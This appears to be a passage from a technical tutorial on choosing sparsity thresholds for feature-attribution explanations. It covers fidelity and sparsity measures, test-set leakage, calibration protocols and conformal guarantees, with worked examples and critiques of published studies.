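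$$\tilde s_i = s_i^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose three words have scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.42. Raising each score to the power $\alpha = 1/2$ gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average the target of 0.6. The words' ranking doesn't change. When every method's scores are adjusted to the same target average, each method keeps the same expected share of the text in Soft-NS and removes the same expected share in Soft-NC. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

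After the correction, random scores had the lowest sufficiency on film reviews for both main language models tested, Llama and Mistral. No method clearly won on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness over five datasets for both models, but one of its leads was only 0.520 to 0.517. The other, 0.919 to 0.887, depended on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions where the values were several times larger than elsewhere, and Grad-ELLM would have come fourth without it.

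Random scores also did better on corrected comprehensiveness than on corrected sufficiency. On one model they beat three of the eight real methods.

The curves show that on SST2, a set of short film-review excerpts, the attribution methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the model kept more than about half the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs the surrounding words as context or whether the methods rank the top words badly. Either way, the result doesn't support a threshold that keeps 10% of the words. But it doesn't test such a threshold directly, because soft perturbation draws words at random, while a threshold always keeps the highest-scoring ones.

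### Different measures of sparsity

Comparing explanations at equal sparsity also requires choosing a measure of sparsity. One measure is the share of features dropped, which describes the explanation after thresholding. Others describe how concentrated the relevance scores are before thresholding.

The simplest is the mass around zero, the share of scores with a magnitude below some small value. Entropy first turns the magnitudes into shares $p_i$ that sum to 1:

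$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|R_i|}{\sum_j |R_j|}$$

Lower entropy means a more concentrated explanation. The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, sorts the magnitudes from smallest to largest, written here as $m_1 \le \dots \le m_K$:

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{K} i\, m_i}{K\sum_{i=1}^{K} m_i} - \frac{K+1}{K}$$

It is 0 when all features have equal magnitudes and close to 1 when one feature out of many has all the relevance.

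The measures can disagree about which explanation is sparser. Earlier, we added 100 weak features with magnitudes of 0.05 to the six-feature example. The measures change as follows:

| Measure | Six features | With 100 weak features | Sparser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share dropped at a magnitude threshold of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.97 | yes |
| Share of magnitudes below 0.1 | 0 | 0.94 | yes |
| Gini index | 0.26 | 0.52 | yes |
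| Entropy | 1.68 | 3.61 | no |

Entropy behaves like a count of important features. About 5.4 equally important features would give an entropy of 1.68, and about 37 would give 3.61. The other three measures are relative to the total number of features, so adding weak features makes the explanation look sparser. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, $\ln K$, would make it relative too. Unlike the Gini index and entropy, the mass around zero also depends on the scale of the scores.

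The share of features dropped is the only sparsity measure that changes with the threshold, and the only one that describes what the reader sees. A high Gini index suggests that a short explanation may be possible, but the scores could be concentrated on the wrong features. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) therefore report sparseness alongside tests of faithfulness in *NObSP*, a method that splits a prediction into one function per feature. They warn that no single measure is neutral between families of methods.

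The unit of removal also matters. Class activation maps are heatmaps that highlight regions of an image, and Caicedo and colleagues test them by deleting whole regions because single pixels are too fine for such coarse maps. If a map stretches 49 cells over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an explanation that keeps 1,024 pixels keeps the equivalent of one cell.

### When the model sees unfamiliar inputs

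Sundararajan and his co-authors cautioned that removing features can lower the output simply because the altered input is unlike the training data. Zheng and colleagues measured this effect by removing features at random. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent. The last column is for copies of the models that had extra training on inputs with random features missing.

| Model and data | Intact | 5% removed | 10% removed | Retrained copy, 10% removed |
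|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, small photographs | 73.2 | 56.7 | 41.8 | 73.0 |
| Vision transformer, same photographs | 50.3 | 46.2 | 39.9 | 47.3 |
| LSTM, boiler sensors | 80.1 | 67.8 | 61.5 | 73.2 |
| LSTM, film-review sentences | 82.5 | 80.3 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Transformer, same sentences | 80.9 | 77.3 | 73.3 | 78.9 |

Blacking out a tenth of the pixels lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 31 percentage points. The retrained copy lost almost no accuracy, so the remaining pixels still contained enough information to classify the photographs. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from its unfamiliarity with the gaps. An explanation with a sparsity of 0.9 removes nine times as many pixels, so a poor sufficiency score could have the same cause. The text models were much less sensitive to gaps.

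A quick check before trusting a fidelity score is to remove 5 or 10% of the features at random and see how much accuracy falls. If it barely falls, Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler measures. However, short explanations remove far more than 10% of the features, so passing this check doesn't guarantee that the model stays accurate at higher sparsity.

### How F-Fidelity works

F-Fidelity is Zheng and colleagues' attempt to keep the altered inputs familiar. It has four steps:

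1. Copy the model and train the copy further on inputs from which a random share of features, up to $\beta$, is missing. The default for $\beta$ is 0.1. This step uses no explanations, so the same copy can test every method.
2. Take the $s$ features with the highest relevance scores as the kept set.
3. For fidelity plus, remove a random half of the kept set, but never more than a share $\beta$ of the whole input. For fidelity minus, do the same to the features outside the kept set.
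4. Repeat the random removal 50 times and average the change in label agreement.

With $K$ features in total and a default $\alpha$ of 0.5, the number removed from the kept set is

$$\min(\alpha s,\; \beta K)$$

The limit ensures that no test removes more of the input than was removed when training the copy. ROAR also retrains on altered inputs, but it needs a new model for every attribution method, and the pattern of removed features can itself reveal the correct label. Comparing two methods on 2,000 images took 7,378 seconds with ROAR and 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity.

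Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on the noisy copies of explanations described above. As noise increases, the kept set contains fewer important features, so fidelity plus should fall. A perfect measure would have a rank correlation of -1 with the noise level. R-Fidelity, an earlier measure by several of the same researchers, also limits removal to a random part of the features but doesn't retrain the model. These are the correlations for fidelity plus, averaged over the curve, with ResNet as the model:

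| Photographs and attribution method | Plain | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | -0.68 | -0.66 | -1.00 | -1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | +0.81 | +0.99 | +0.20 | -0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | +0.77 | +0.98 | +0.26 | -0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | -0.69 | -0.83 | -1.00 | -1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GradCAM | -0.97 | +0.63 | -1.00 | -1.00 |

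In two rows, plain fidelity plus mostly ranked noisier explanations above cleaner ones. This is probably because GradCAM and LayerCAM highlight compact areas, while noise scatters the removed pixels across the picture, and scattered gaps may disrupt the network more than one missing patch. F-Fidelity was best or tied for best in every row, though its -0.26 for LayerCAM is a weak result. Random, limited removal accounts for much of the improvement, since R-Fidelity was already perfect in three of the five rows.

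For fidelity minus, all four measures had near-perfect correlations in the image tests, but unfamiliar inputs could still have distorted the scores. Noisier explanations keep more scattered pixels, so any drop in score from unfamiliar inputs would follow the order the test expects. On text, plain fidelity did about as well as F-Fidelity, which fits the text models' tolerance of missing words.

The noise test shows that a measure can separate a good explanation from a degraded one. Choosing a threshold requires finer distinctions, and F-Fidelity has two drawbacks for that purpose.

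One limitation is that F-Fidelity never shows the model the kept features alone. Suppose an input has 1,000 features and the explanation keeps 100. To compute fidelity minus, F-Fidelity removes only 100 of the 900 dropped features, so the model still sees the other 800. The result measures whether a typical small part of the dropped features matters, and it can look excellent even if the kept features would fail by themselves. If twenty weak features among the dropped ones together produce the prediction, as in the earlier example, removing a ninth of the dropped features will usually leave most of the twenty in place.

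The other drawback is that it tests a retrained copy rather than the model being explained. Zheng and colleagues found that the copies disagreed more with the original as $\beta$ rose. At the default $\beta$ of 0.1, the ResNet's accuracy on intact images was almost unchanged, at 73.1%, but the vision transformer's fell from 50.3% to 46.9%. They also compared GradCAM heatmaps for the original and retrained models on some images and found them similar, which is reassuring but limited evidence.

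### Can F-Fidelity find the right size?

Zheng and colleagues also claim that plotting fidelity plus against the size of the kept set shows how many features are truly important. Suppose 200 of 1,000 features matter equally, the rest don't matter, and the scores rank the important ones first. The table shows how many important features F-Fidelity removes on average, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The more it removes, the higher the measured fidelity plus.

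| Features kept | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 |
| 400 | 25 | 100 |
| 800 | 12.5 | 50 |

With fewer than 200 features kept, every feature removed is important, so the number grows with the kept set until it reaches the limit of $\beta K$. With more than 200 kept, unimportant features lower the share of important ones in the draw. For $\beta = 0.05$, the numbers are flat from 100 to 200 and then fall, while for $\beta = 0.2$ they are flat from 200 to 400. The true size is where one flat stretch ends and the other begins, so comparing several values of $\beta$ can identify it.

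The accompanying theorem proves that expected fidelity plus rises up to the size of the most important group, $c_1$, and falls once the kept set is larger than both $c_1$ and $\beta K/\alpha$. It relies on strong assumptions:

- The features divide into tiers of importance, and the sizes of the tiers are the same for every input.
- The chance of a correct answer depends only on how many features from each tier remain, and a higher tier always takes priority over the lower ones.
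- The explanation ranks features by their Shapley values.
- The retrained copy handles the removal of up to a share $\beta$ of the features without error.

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits, resized to cover 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the image. The curves changed direction near the right sizes, but with smooth bends instead of sharp corners. This is a favourable case, because the background is irrelevant and the researchers controlled the digit's size. In the six-feature example, every feature has a different score, so there is no group of equally scored features to find. And because the theorem assumes fixed tier sizes, it yields one number for a whole dataset, although a long review and a short one may need very different numbers of words.

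### Measures that prefer different explanations

Even with familiar inputs and equal sparsity, two sound measures can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure called infidelity. Infidelity changes the input by random amounts $I$, uses the relevance scores to predict the change in output, and averages the squared error:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(R^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

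Their proof uses a model with four features, all turned on, that outputs 20. Turning off each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Three explanations score the features differently, and thresholding keeps the two highest-scoring features in each. Infidelity is measured here only by removing single features.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Kept | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
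|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it does worst on the other two measures. Feature 1 matters a lot when the other three features are present, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1.

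Interactions cause the disagreement between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In an additive model, sufficiency is the total of the dropped scores and comprehensiveness is the total of the kept scores, so they add up to $f(x) - R_0$. When one improves, so does the other, so they rank all kept sets in the same order. In Shanklin and colleagues' model, which outputs 0 with all features off, the two would add up to 20 if the model were additive, but they add up to 33, 28 and 33. Checking this sum on a real model is a quick way to see whether the choice of measure is likely to matter.

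The proof shows that such reversals can occur, but not how often. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reversals are more than measurement error, because an explanation's list of features could mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. Which one matters depends on how people will use the explanation.

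### Credit notices with a fixed number of reasons

Shanklin and colleagues apply this argument to American credit-denial notices. The Wells Fargo procedure names a fixed number of factors with the largest Shapley contributions, so the sparsity is set before the scores are known. They show that for notices of equal length, this selection is equivalent to maximising a fidelity measure. The measure is calculated by replacing groups of the applicant's factors with values from an approved reference profile. A notice scores higher when its named factors are among those replaced in the cases where the predicted risk falls most.

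Their example has four factors. A short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but have no effect separately. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, so the contributions are 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, and a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. We can compare that notice with two others by what the named factors do alone and what happens when they are corrected:

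| Reasons named | Increase from these factors alone | Decrease if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 4 | 4 |
| Delinquency, utilisation | 3 | **7** |

Sufficiency favours the first notice, which the procedure also selects, while comprehensiveness favours the third. The third would be more useful to an applicant who wants to improve the application or find an error in it, because correcting utilisation alone removes 4 from the log-odds. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the first notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

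Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that notices should rank factors by the effect of correcting each one. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would credit neither. They find stronger support for choosing a reference profile close to the approval boundary, since the notice should explain why the applicant fell short. The published illustration of the procedure uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

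A fixed number of reasons is also hard to reconcile with the rule that a notice may not omit a principal reason. In the example, a limit of two reasons drops the other two factors regardless of their importance, although each contributes 2, close to the 2.5 for inquiries.

### The best threshold depends on the measure

When the number of kept features isn't fixed, the measure also affects how many to keep. The first explanation of Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model, for example, gives scores of 12, 3, 2 and 1. If removing the kept set must at least halve the output of 20, the shortest set that passes is feature 1, because removing it lowers the output to 8. If the kept set alone must preserve at least half the output, the shortest set that passes is features 1, 2 and 3, which give 19, while feature 1 alone gives 0 and features 1 and 2 give 1.

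| Test | Highest threshold that passes | Features kept | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the kept set at least halves the output | 12 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The kept set preserves at least half the output | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.25 |

The model, the scores and the 50% standard are the same, but one threshold is six times the other. Anyone fitting a threshold to data therefore has to decide first what the explanation should show. With a threshold fitted to comprehensiveness, the explanation would correctly show that feature 1 matters, but the model outputs 0 when given feature 1 alone.

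## Choosing a threshold without using the test set

Once researchers have chosen a measure of fidelity, they can fit the threshold to examples. These examples must be separate from the *test set*, which is reserved for reporting final results. If researchers fit the threshold to the test set, the reported results will usually be better than readers can expect on new inputs.

### How information leaks into a threshold

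The most direct leak is to set the size of the kept set from the known answer, such as keeping six edges because the houses in BA-Shapes have six. Himmelhuber and colleagues object that this is "leaking information", because someone explaining a real prediction rarely knows how large the right explanation is. It can also inflate the explainer's score. If all six edges of the house rank first, keeping six gives perfect precision and recall, while any other number lowers one of them.

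For text benchmarks, DeYoung and colleagues similarly offer a version of their measures that keeps as many tokens as people marked on average in each dataset. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes this average from the training split, which gives 3 words for short film-review excerpts, 15 for a dataset of grammatical judgements and 9 for one of hateful posts. This keeps the test inputs out of the choice. The average suits a comparison with human marks, but a model may rely on two words where people marked nine.

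Information from the test set also leaks when researchers try many thresholds on it and report the best result. This has been a problem in weakly supervised object localisation, where a classifier trained only on image labels has to show where the object is. Researchers threshold a heatmap, draw a box around the largest remaining region, and compare it with a box drawn by a person. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that some earlier papers had chosen their settings on the test set. Reported accuracy on bird photographs had risen from 49.4% to 62.3%. But when Choe and colleagues gave every method the same tuning data and its own best threshold, the five newest methods showed no major improvement over the original one, class activation mapping (CAM).

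Their protocol reserves the test set for the final report and forbids checking it repeatedly with different settings, but their accuracy measure uses whichever threshold works best on the reported images. Choosing the threshold this way is reasonable for comparing heatmaps, because every method gets the same advantage, but it overstates the accuracy of a threshold fixed in advance.

Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, compared thresholds from the test set with thresholds from held-out images. These are some of the accuracies in per cent, with human-drawn boxes as the reference:

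| Method | Birds, test-set threshold | Birds, held-out threshold | ImageNet, test-set threshold | ImageNet, held-out threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 70.40 | 69.20 | 64.06 | 63.88 |
| HaS | 75.49 | 74.68 | 63.94 | 63.86 |
| ADL | 75.83 | 72.73 | 65.28 | 65.20 |
| SAT | 91.33 | 90.86 | 70.12 | 69.46 |

The gap reaches 3.1 points on birds but stays below 0.7 on ImageNet. The held-out set had 1,000 bird photographs and 10,000 ImageNet photographs, which may partly explain the difference. Test-set bias accounts for only part of the gap, because a threshold chosen on a small or slightly different set of images can also be worse. These figures measure agreement with boxes drawn by people, not fidelity to the model, but choosing a threshold on the test set can bias any measure in the same way.

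Information can also leak through the choice of metric or baseline value. Himmelhuber and colleagues scored GNNExplainer's rankings for shoulder nodes in two ways. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random edge of the house outranks a random edge outside it, was 0.98, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.51. The first score is misleadingly high because nearly all the edges lie outside the house. The choice of baseline value can matter even more, as the MobileNet results for constant and blurred pixels showed. A researcher who sees all these results and reports the best has tuned on the test set, even without changing the threshold.

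*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that a test set also leaks when researchers use it to select methods from other people's papers. A threshold copied from an earlier paper on the same benchmark may therefore already be fitted to the test set.

### The best of twenty thresholds

Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend replacing the fixed number of edges with a grid search "on a test set". They don't say whether the final results should come from the same set. The results should come from a different set, because a search tends to select thresholds that did well by chance on the examples it used.

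Suppose there are twenty candidate thresholds, and with each of them the model keeps its original label on 80% of all possible inputs. We measure this label agreement on 100 inputs. The standard error for one threshold is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

so results of 76% or 84% would be unremarkable. If the twenty thresholds' errors were independent, the best result would on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the truth, or about 87%. On 100 new inputs, the same threshold would average 80% again. There is also a 94% chance that at least one of the twenty reaches 85%, a level that none of them really has.

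In practice, the errors at different thresholds aren't independent, because we test every threshold on the same inputs and the sets of features they keep overlap. Lowering a threshold slightly adds only a few features, so an input that keeps its label at one threshold will usually keep it at the next. If the 100 inputs happen to be easy, all twenty results rise together, and picking the highest adds little to that rise.

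The bias therefore depends on how often two thresholds give the same result, meaning both keep the label or both flip it. If the errors are independent, this happens on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ of the inputs. The table assumes that all pairs of thresholds are equally similar and uses a normal approximation.

| Inputs with the same result | Average result of the best threshold |
|---|---|
| 68% (independent errors) | 87% |
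| 90% | 84% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 100% | 80% |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect for whole models. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Different thresholds applied to the same scores may well give results that agree even more often.

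The size of the test set matters more. Mania and colleagues calculate that 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models, with a 95% probability that every measurement is within a percentage point of the true value. Picking one of twenty thresholds on a test set that large would do little harm. But this calculation assumes that the candidates are chosen in advance. The possible bias is much larger if each new candidate depends on earlier results.

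### Legitimate uses of a test input

Most measures of fidelity need only the model's outputs, not the correct answers. Users can therefore check whether keeping only the features in a new explanation changes the model's label, and add more features if it does. This is also legitimate for a test input, because the input affects only its own explanation.

Fitting one shared threshold on the test inputs and then reporting fidelity on the same inputs isn't legitimate. Although the fit uses no correct labels, it still favours a threshold that happens to do well on those inputs. The same problem applies to fitting shared settings for a search that runs separately on each input, such as how much the output may change before the search adds another feature.

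If the search continues until the label holds, label agreement is 100% by construction and doesn't measure the quality of the relevance scores. The useful result is the fraction of features the search kept. An attribution method that preserves the label with 4% of the features is better on this measure than one that requires 35%. It helps to report the spread as well as the mean, because a mean of 10% could come from nine inputs that require 2% and one that requires 82%.

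In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) search for the best explanation of each text separately. For each possible length, up to a limit of 10% or 20% of the text, they remove the highest-scoring words and measure how much the model's output changes. They keep the length that changes it most. Trying lengths in steps of 2% of the text made the search about seven times faster on long documents.

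They also use the search to choose between attribution methods. The resulting explanations had significantly higher comprehensiveness than those from any single method on all four of their datasets. This is partly true by construction, since comprehensiveness, like the search, measures how far the output moves when the kept words are removed. The sufficiency results are better evidence because the search didn't optimise sufficiency, which was significantly better in 18 of 24 comparisons with single methods.

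### A protocol for setting the threshold

A shared threshold needs a *calibration set*, which contains examples used only to choose it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the data so that the calibration set and the test set share no examples with each other or with the model's training data.
2. Fix the attribution method, the cutting rule, the measure of fidelity, the baseline value and the list of candidate thresholds.
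3. State a fidelity target, such as the same label from the kept set for at least 90% of inputs.
4. Measure every candidate on the calibration set and choose the sparsest one that meets the target.
5. Freeze that threshold.
6. Run it on the test set once, and report the fidelity with an interval, together with the sparsity.

Related inputs should go on the same side of the split. DeYoung and colleagues keep passages from the same source document together in nearly all their datasets. In BA-Shapes, splitting by house would make sense because two nodes in one house share most of their explanation. Training examples are a poor substitute for a calibration set because the model may be unusually confident about them and keep its label after cuts that would change the label on new inputs.

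The target in step 3 is necessary because a search for the highest fidelity would often choose to keep every feature. Suppose the rule keeps features whose magnitude is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest, and 500 calibration inputs give these invented results:

| $c$ | Sparsity | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 97.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 95.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 93.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 90.4% |
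| 0.5 | 0.94 | 85.2% |

The sparsest candidate that meets the 90% target is $c = 0.4$. On the test set, the label stays the same for 442 of 500 inputs, or 88.4%, with a 95% interval from 85.3% to 90.9%. This is slightly below the target, but the true rate could be on either side of it. Going back to $c = 0.3$ after seeing this result would turn the test set into a second calibration set, and a fair report would then need new data.

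A small shortfall is not surprising, because the sparsest candidate that passes may have passed by luck. One precaution is to require higher fidelity on the calibration set, such as 93% when the real target is 90%. Conformal methods, such as the one in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025), replace this informal margin with a statistical guarantee. If no candidate meets the target, the scores don't support a short explanation at that level of fidelity, which is also worth reporting.

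Fitting a threshold to fidelity, unlike fitting it to human marks, requires no labels for the calibration inputs. Poor labels can lead to a poor threshold. Murtaza and colleagues replaced the human boxes in their held-out set with boxes from automatic tools. On birds, boxes from Selective Search had an average overlap score of 40% with the human ones. CAM's accuracy was 22.79% with a threshold chosen using these boxes, while the same model reached 61.20% with a threshold chosen on the test set. Fitting to fidelity avoids labelling errors because the reference is the model's own output on the full input.

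### Small datasets, rare classes and changed data

With only 100 or 200 examples, a single split leaves too few on each side. Five-fold cross-validation makes better use of them by dividing them into five parts, choosing a threshold on four, measuring its fidelity on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been held out once. The pooled result estimates how well the whole procedure works. The final threshold can then be chosen using all the examples. If the five thresholds differ widely, there are too few examples to choose one reliably.

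Averaging each threshold's fidelity over the five parts and reporting the best average is a common shortcut, but it removes none of the selection bias shown in the example with twenty thresholds. The model is fixed, so a threshold's result on one input doesn't depend on the other inputs, and if the parts are equal in size, the average is the same as the result on all the data at once. Retraining the model for each part is also a mistake, because that would test explanations of five different models.

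Rare classes can fail without affecting the average much. Suppose a calibration set has 1,000 inputs and the model assigns 20 of them to a rare class. If the label stays the same for 95% of the others but only 40% of the rare class, overall agreement is still 93.9%, which passes a 90% target. This happened with the top nodes of the BA-Shapes houses, whose labels flipped far more often than average. Setting a target for each class would expose such failures. These should be the classes the model predicts, since users won't know the correct ones.

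Twenty examples are too few to confirm that a class meets its target, though. If the label stays the same for 18 of them, the 95% interval runs from 70% to 97%. Collecting more calibration inputs for that class would help, and this is easier when they need no labels. Until then, a lower threshold for the rare class would usually be safer than the shared one.

A threshold may also stop working when the data or the model changes. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) found that the best thresholds for heatmaps were "vastly different across data and architectures", although the heatmaps were about equally good. It again measured agreement with human marks, but a change in the distribution of scores can affect fidelity in the same way. The threshold therefore needs recalibrating after a change in the model, attribution method, baseline value or division into features.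 For changes in the data, users can regularly run the kept sets of recent inputs through the model and recalibrate when label agreement drops.

### Published thresholds from separate data

Papers that set a threshold on separate data often aim at something other than fidelity. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), for example, finds the passages and images in a long document that support an answer. It uses a labelled "probe set" to choose separate thresholds for text and images that maximize F1, then applies them to new questions. The choice of data is sound, but the thresholds are tuned for correct citations, and a passage can be the right one to cite even if the model didn't rely on it. F-Fidelity's estimate of the right explanation size is better suited to choosing a threshold for fidelity, provided that it also comes from data outside the test set.

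An older example comes from chemical engineering. Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021), in *Explainability*, trained networks to detect faults in the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 measured variables. They computed LRP scores for the correctly classified training examples and averaged them for each variable. Then they dropped every variable whose average $\bar R_i$ fell below a fraction $\lambda$ of the largest:

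$$\bar R_i < \lambda \max_j \bar R_j$$

The paper describes $\lambda$ as a setting to choose on validation data, starting from 0.01. After each cut, the researchers retrained the network, and they repeated the process as long as validation accuracy stayed the same or improved. The number of variables fell from 52 to 30 and then to 24, while test accuracy rose from 91.55% to 93.23%. Adding earlier readings of the remaining variables and pruning again raised test accuracy to 96.43%.

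This threshold selects inputs for a new model and doesn't shorten the explanation of a prediction by the old model, which may still have used the dropped variables. Averaging signed scores is also risky, because a variable that strongly supports some predictions and opposes others can average near zero. The layer sizes also changed between some rounds, so dropping variables may not account for all of the improvement.

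The study's use of the test set is also inconsistent. One section describes setting $\lambda$ on validation data, but the step-by-step summary includes redesigning the network if its test accuracy is unsatisfactory and computing the relevance scores on the test set. If Agarwal and colleagues followed that summary, the test set influenced both the networks and the choice of variables, and the reported accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

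## Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold tuned on a calibration set can miss its target on new inputs, as in the example where label agreement was 88.4% against a target of 90%. Some methods set the threshold so that an error rate has a proven limit. Conformal calibration limits how often dropping features changes the model's label. Knockoffs and related tests limit the share of irrelevant features among those selected.

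### Conformal calibration

Alkhatib and Lowry, in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, set the threshold in three steps:

1. For each calibration input, find the highest threshold whose kept set gives the model's original label.
2. Sort these values and take one near the bottom. Its exact position depends on the error rate the user accepts.
3. Use that value as the threshold for every new input.

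In symbols, the value for calibration input $i$ is

$$\sigma_i = \max\{\, t : \hat y(x_{i,S_t}) = \hat y(x_i) \,\}, \qquad S_t = \{\, j : R_j \ge t \,\}$$

Suppose 19 calibration inputs give these sorted values: 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.52. For an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the second-smallest value, 0.05.

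The reasoning depends only on rank. The value for a new input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The threshold is too high for that input only if its value falls below 0.05, which puts it in one of the lowest two places. The probability of this is 2/20, or 10%.

With $k$ calibration inputs and an accepted error rate of $\epsilon$, the right position is $\epsilon(k+1)$, rounded down. If the result is zero, there are too few calibration inputs and the only safe choice is to keep every feature. A 10% error rate needs at least 9 calibration inputs, and a 1% error rate needs at least 99.

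The formula that Alkhatib and Lowry print appears to pick the next value up:

$$\sigma_\epsilon = \sup\Big\{\, \sigma : \frac{|\{i : \sigma_i \ge \sigma\}| + 1}{k+1} \ge 1 - \epsilon \,\Big\}$$

With 19 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this requires at least 17 values at or above the threshold. The third-smallest value, 0.08, qualifies, but its error rate is 3/20, or 15%. Deleting the "+1" from the numerator gives the second-smallest value, which matches the standard rule in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). The published code uses a percentile function that interpolates between neighbouring values and would return about 0.074 here. With thousands of calibration inputs, moving the threshold by one position makes almost no difference.

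The 10% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 19 inputs, there is about an 8% chance of drawing a set whose threshold is too high for more than 20% of new inputs. A larger calibration set makes this much less likely.

Conformal calibration is most useful when checking every new explanation for a label flip would take too much time or computation, because all the testing happens beforehand.

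### Results on six image datasets

Alkhatib and Lowry tested the method with five explainers (Saliency, InputXGradient, KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP and FastSHAP) on six image datasets. They used ResNet50 classifiers and replaced removed pixels with the average value of the training images.

One version of the method keeps or drops individual pixels. Another divides the image into regions of similar neighbouring pixels and keeps a whole region when enough of its pixels reach the threshold. FastSHAP, which trains a second network to estimate Shapley values quickly, usually gave the shortest explanations. These are its results at 95% confidence, meaning an accepted error rate of 5%:

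| Dataset | Pixels kept, pixel by pixel | Label agreement | Pixels kept, by region | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 30% | 0.869 | 24% | 0.930 |
| Cards | 91% | 0.936 | 66% | 0.970 |
| Dogs and Cats | 19% | 0.887 | 36% | 0.949 |
| Imagenette | 37% | 0.848 | 37% | 0.960 |
| Flowers 102 | 99.6% | 0.981 | 95% | 0.927 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 82% | 0.876 | 57% | 0.905 |

On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the region and pixel versions both kept about 37% of the pixels. The region version met its 95% target, while the pixel version missed it by ten percentage points. The pixel version missed the target on five of the six datasets, and on the sixth it kept nearly the whole image. The region version came closer but was still clearly below target on Animals 10, Flowers 102 and Oxford-IIIT Pet.

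The paper also compares the label agreement of all five explainers, but its figures for the Cards dataset appear to contain a copying error. The four numbers listed for FastSHAP, GradientSHAP, Saliency and InputXGradient are identical to FastSHAP's results at confidence levels of 99%, 95%, 90% and 85%. The table above uses the figures for FastSHAP alone.

An explanation can meet the target without being useful. On Imagenette, KernelSHAP's cuts by region had a label agreement of 0.957 and kept 95.5% of the pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 0.208. With that average, the standard deviation can't be much above 0.207, and it gets that high only if every explanation keeps all of the pixels or none of them. So nearly every explanation must have kept either almost the whole image or almost nothing.

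### The gap in the guarantee

Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall of ten percentage points on Imagenette. With 2,924 calibration images and 1,001 test images, random variation has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the mistake in the quantile formula adds about 0.03.

The proof has a gap that could account for it. The proof limits the chance that the shared threshold is higher than the new input's own value, $\sigma_{\text{new}}$, and treats the label as safe if the threshold is lower. But a lower threshold keeps more features, and the extra features can flip the label.

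The six-feature example shows how this can happen if we cut by magnitude. Feature A alone gives the right answer, "yes", so the highest threshold that preserves the label is 2.0. Suppose calibration on other inputs sets the shared threshold at 1.4. Because this is below 2.0, the input counts as a success in the proof. But at 1.4 we keep both A and F, so the output is -0.5 and the answer is "no".

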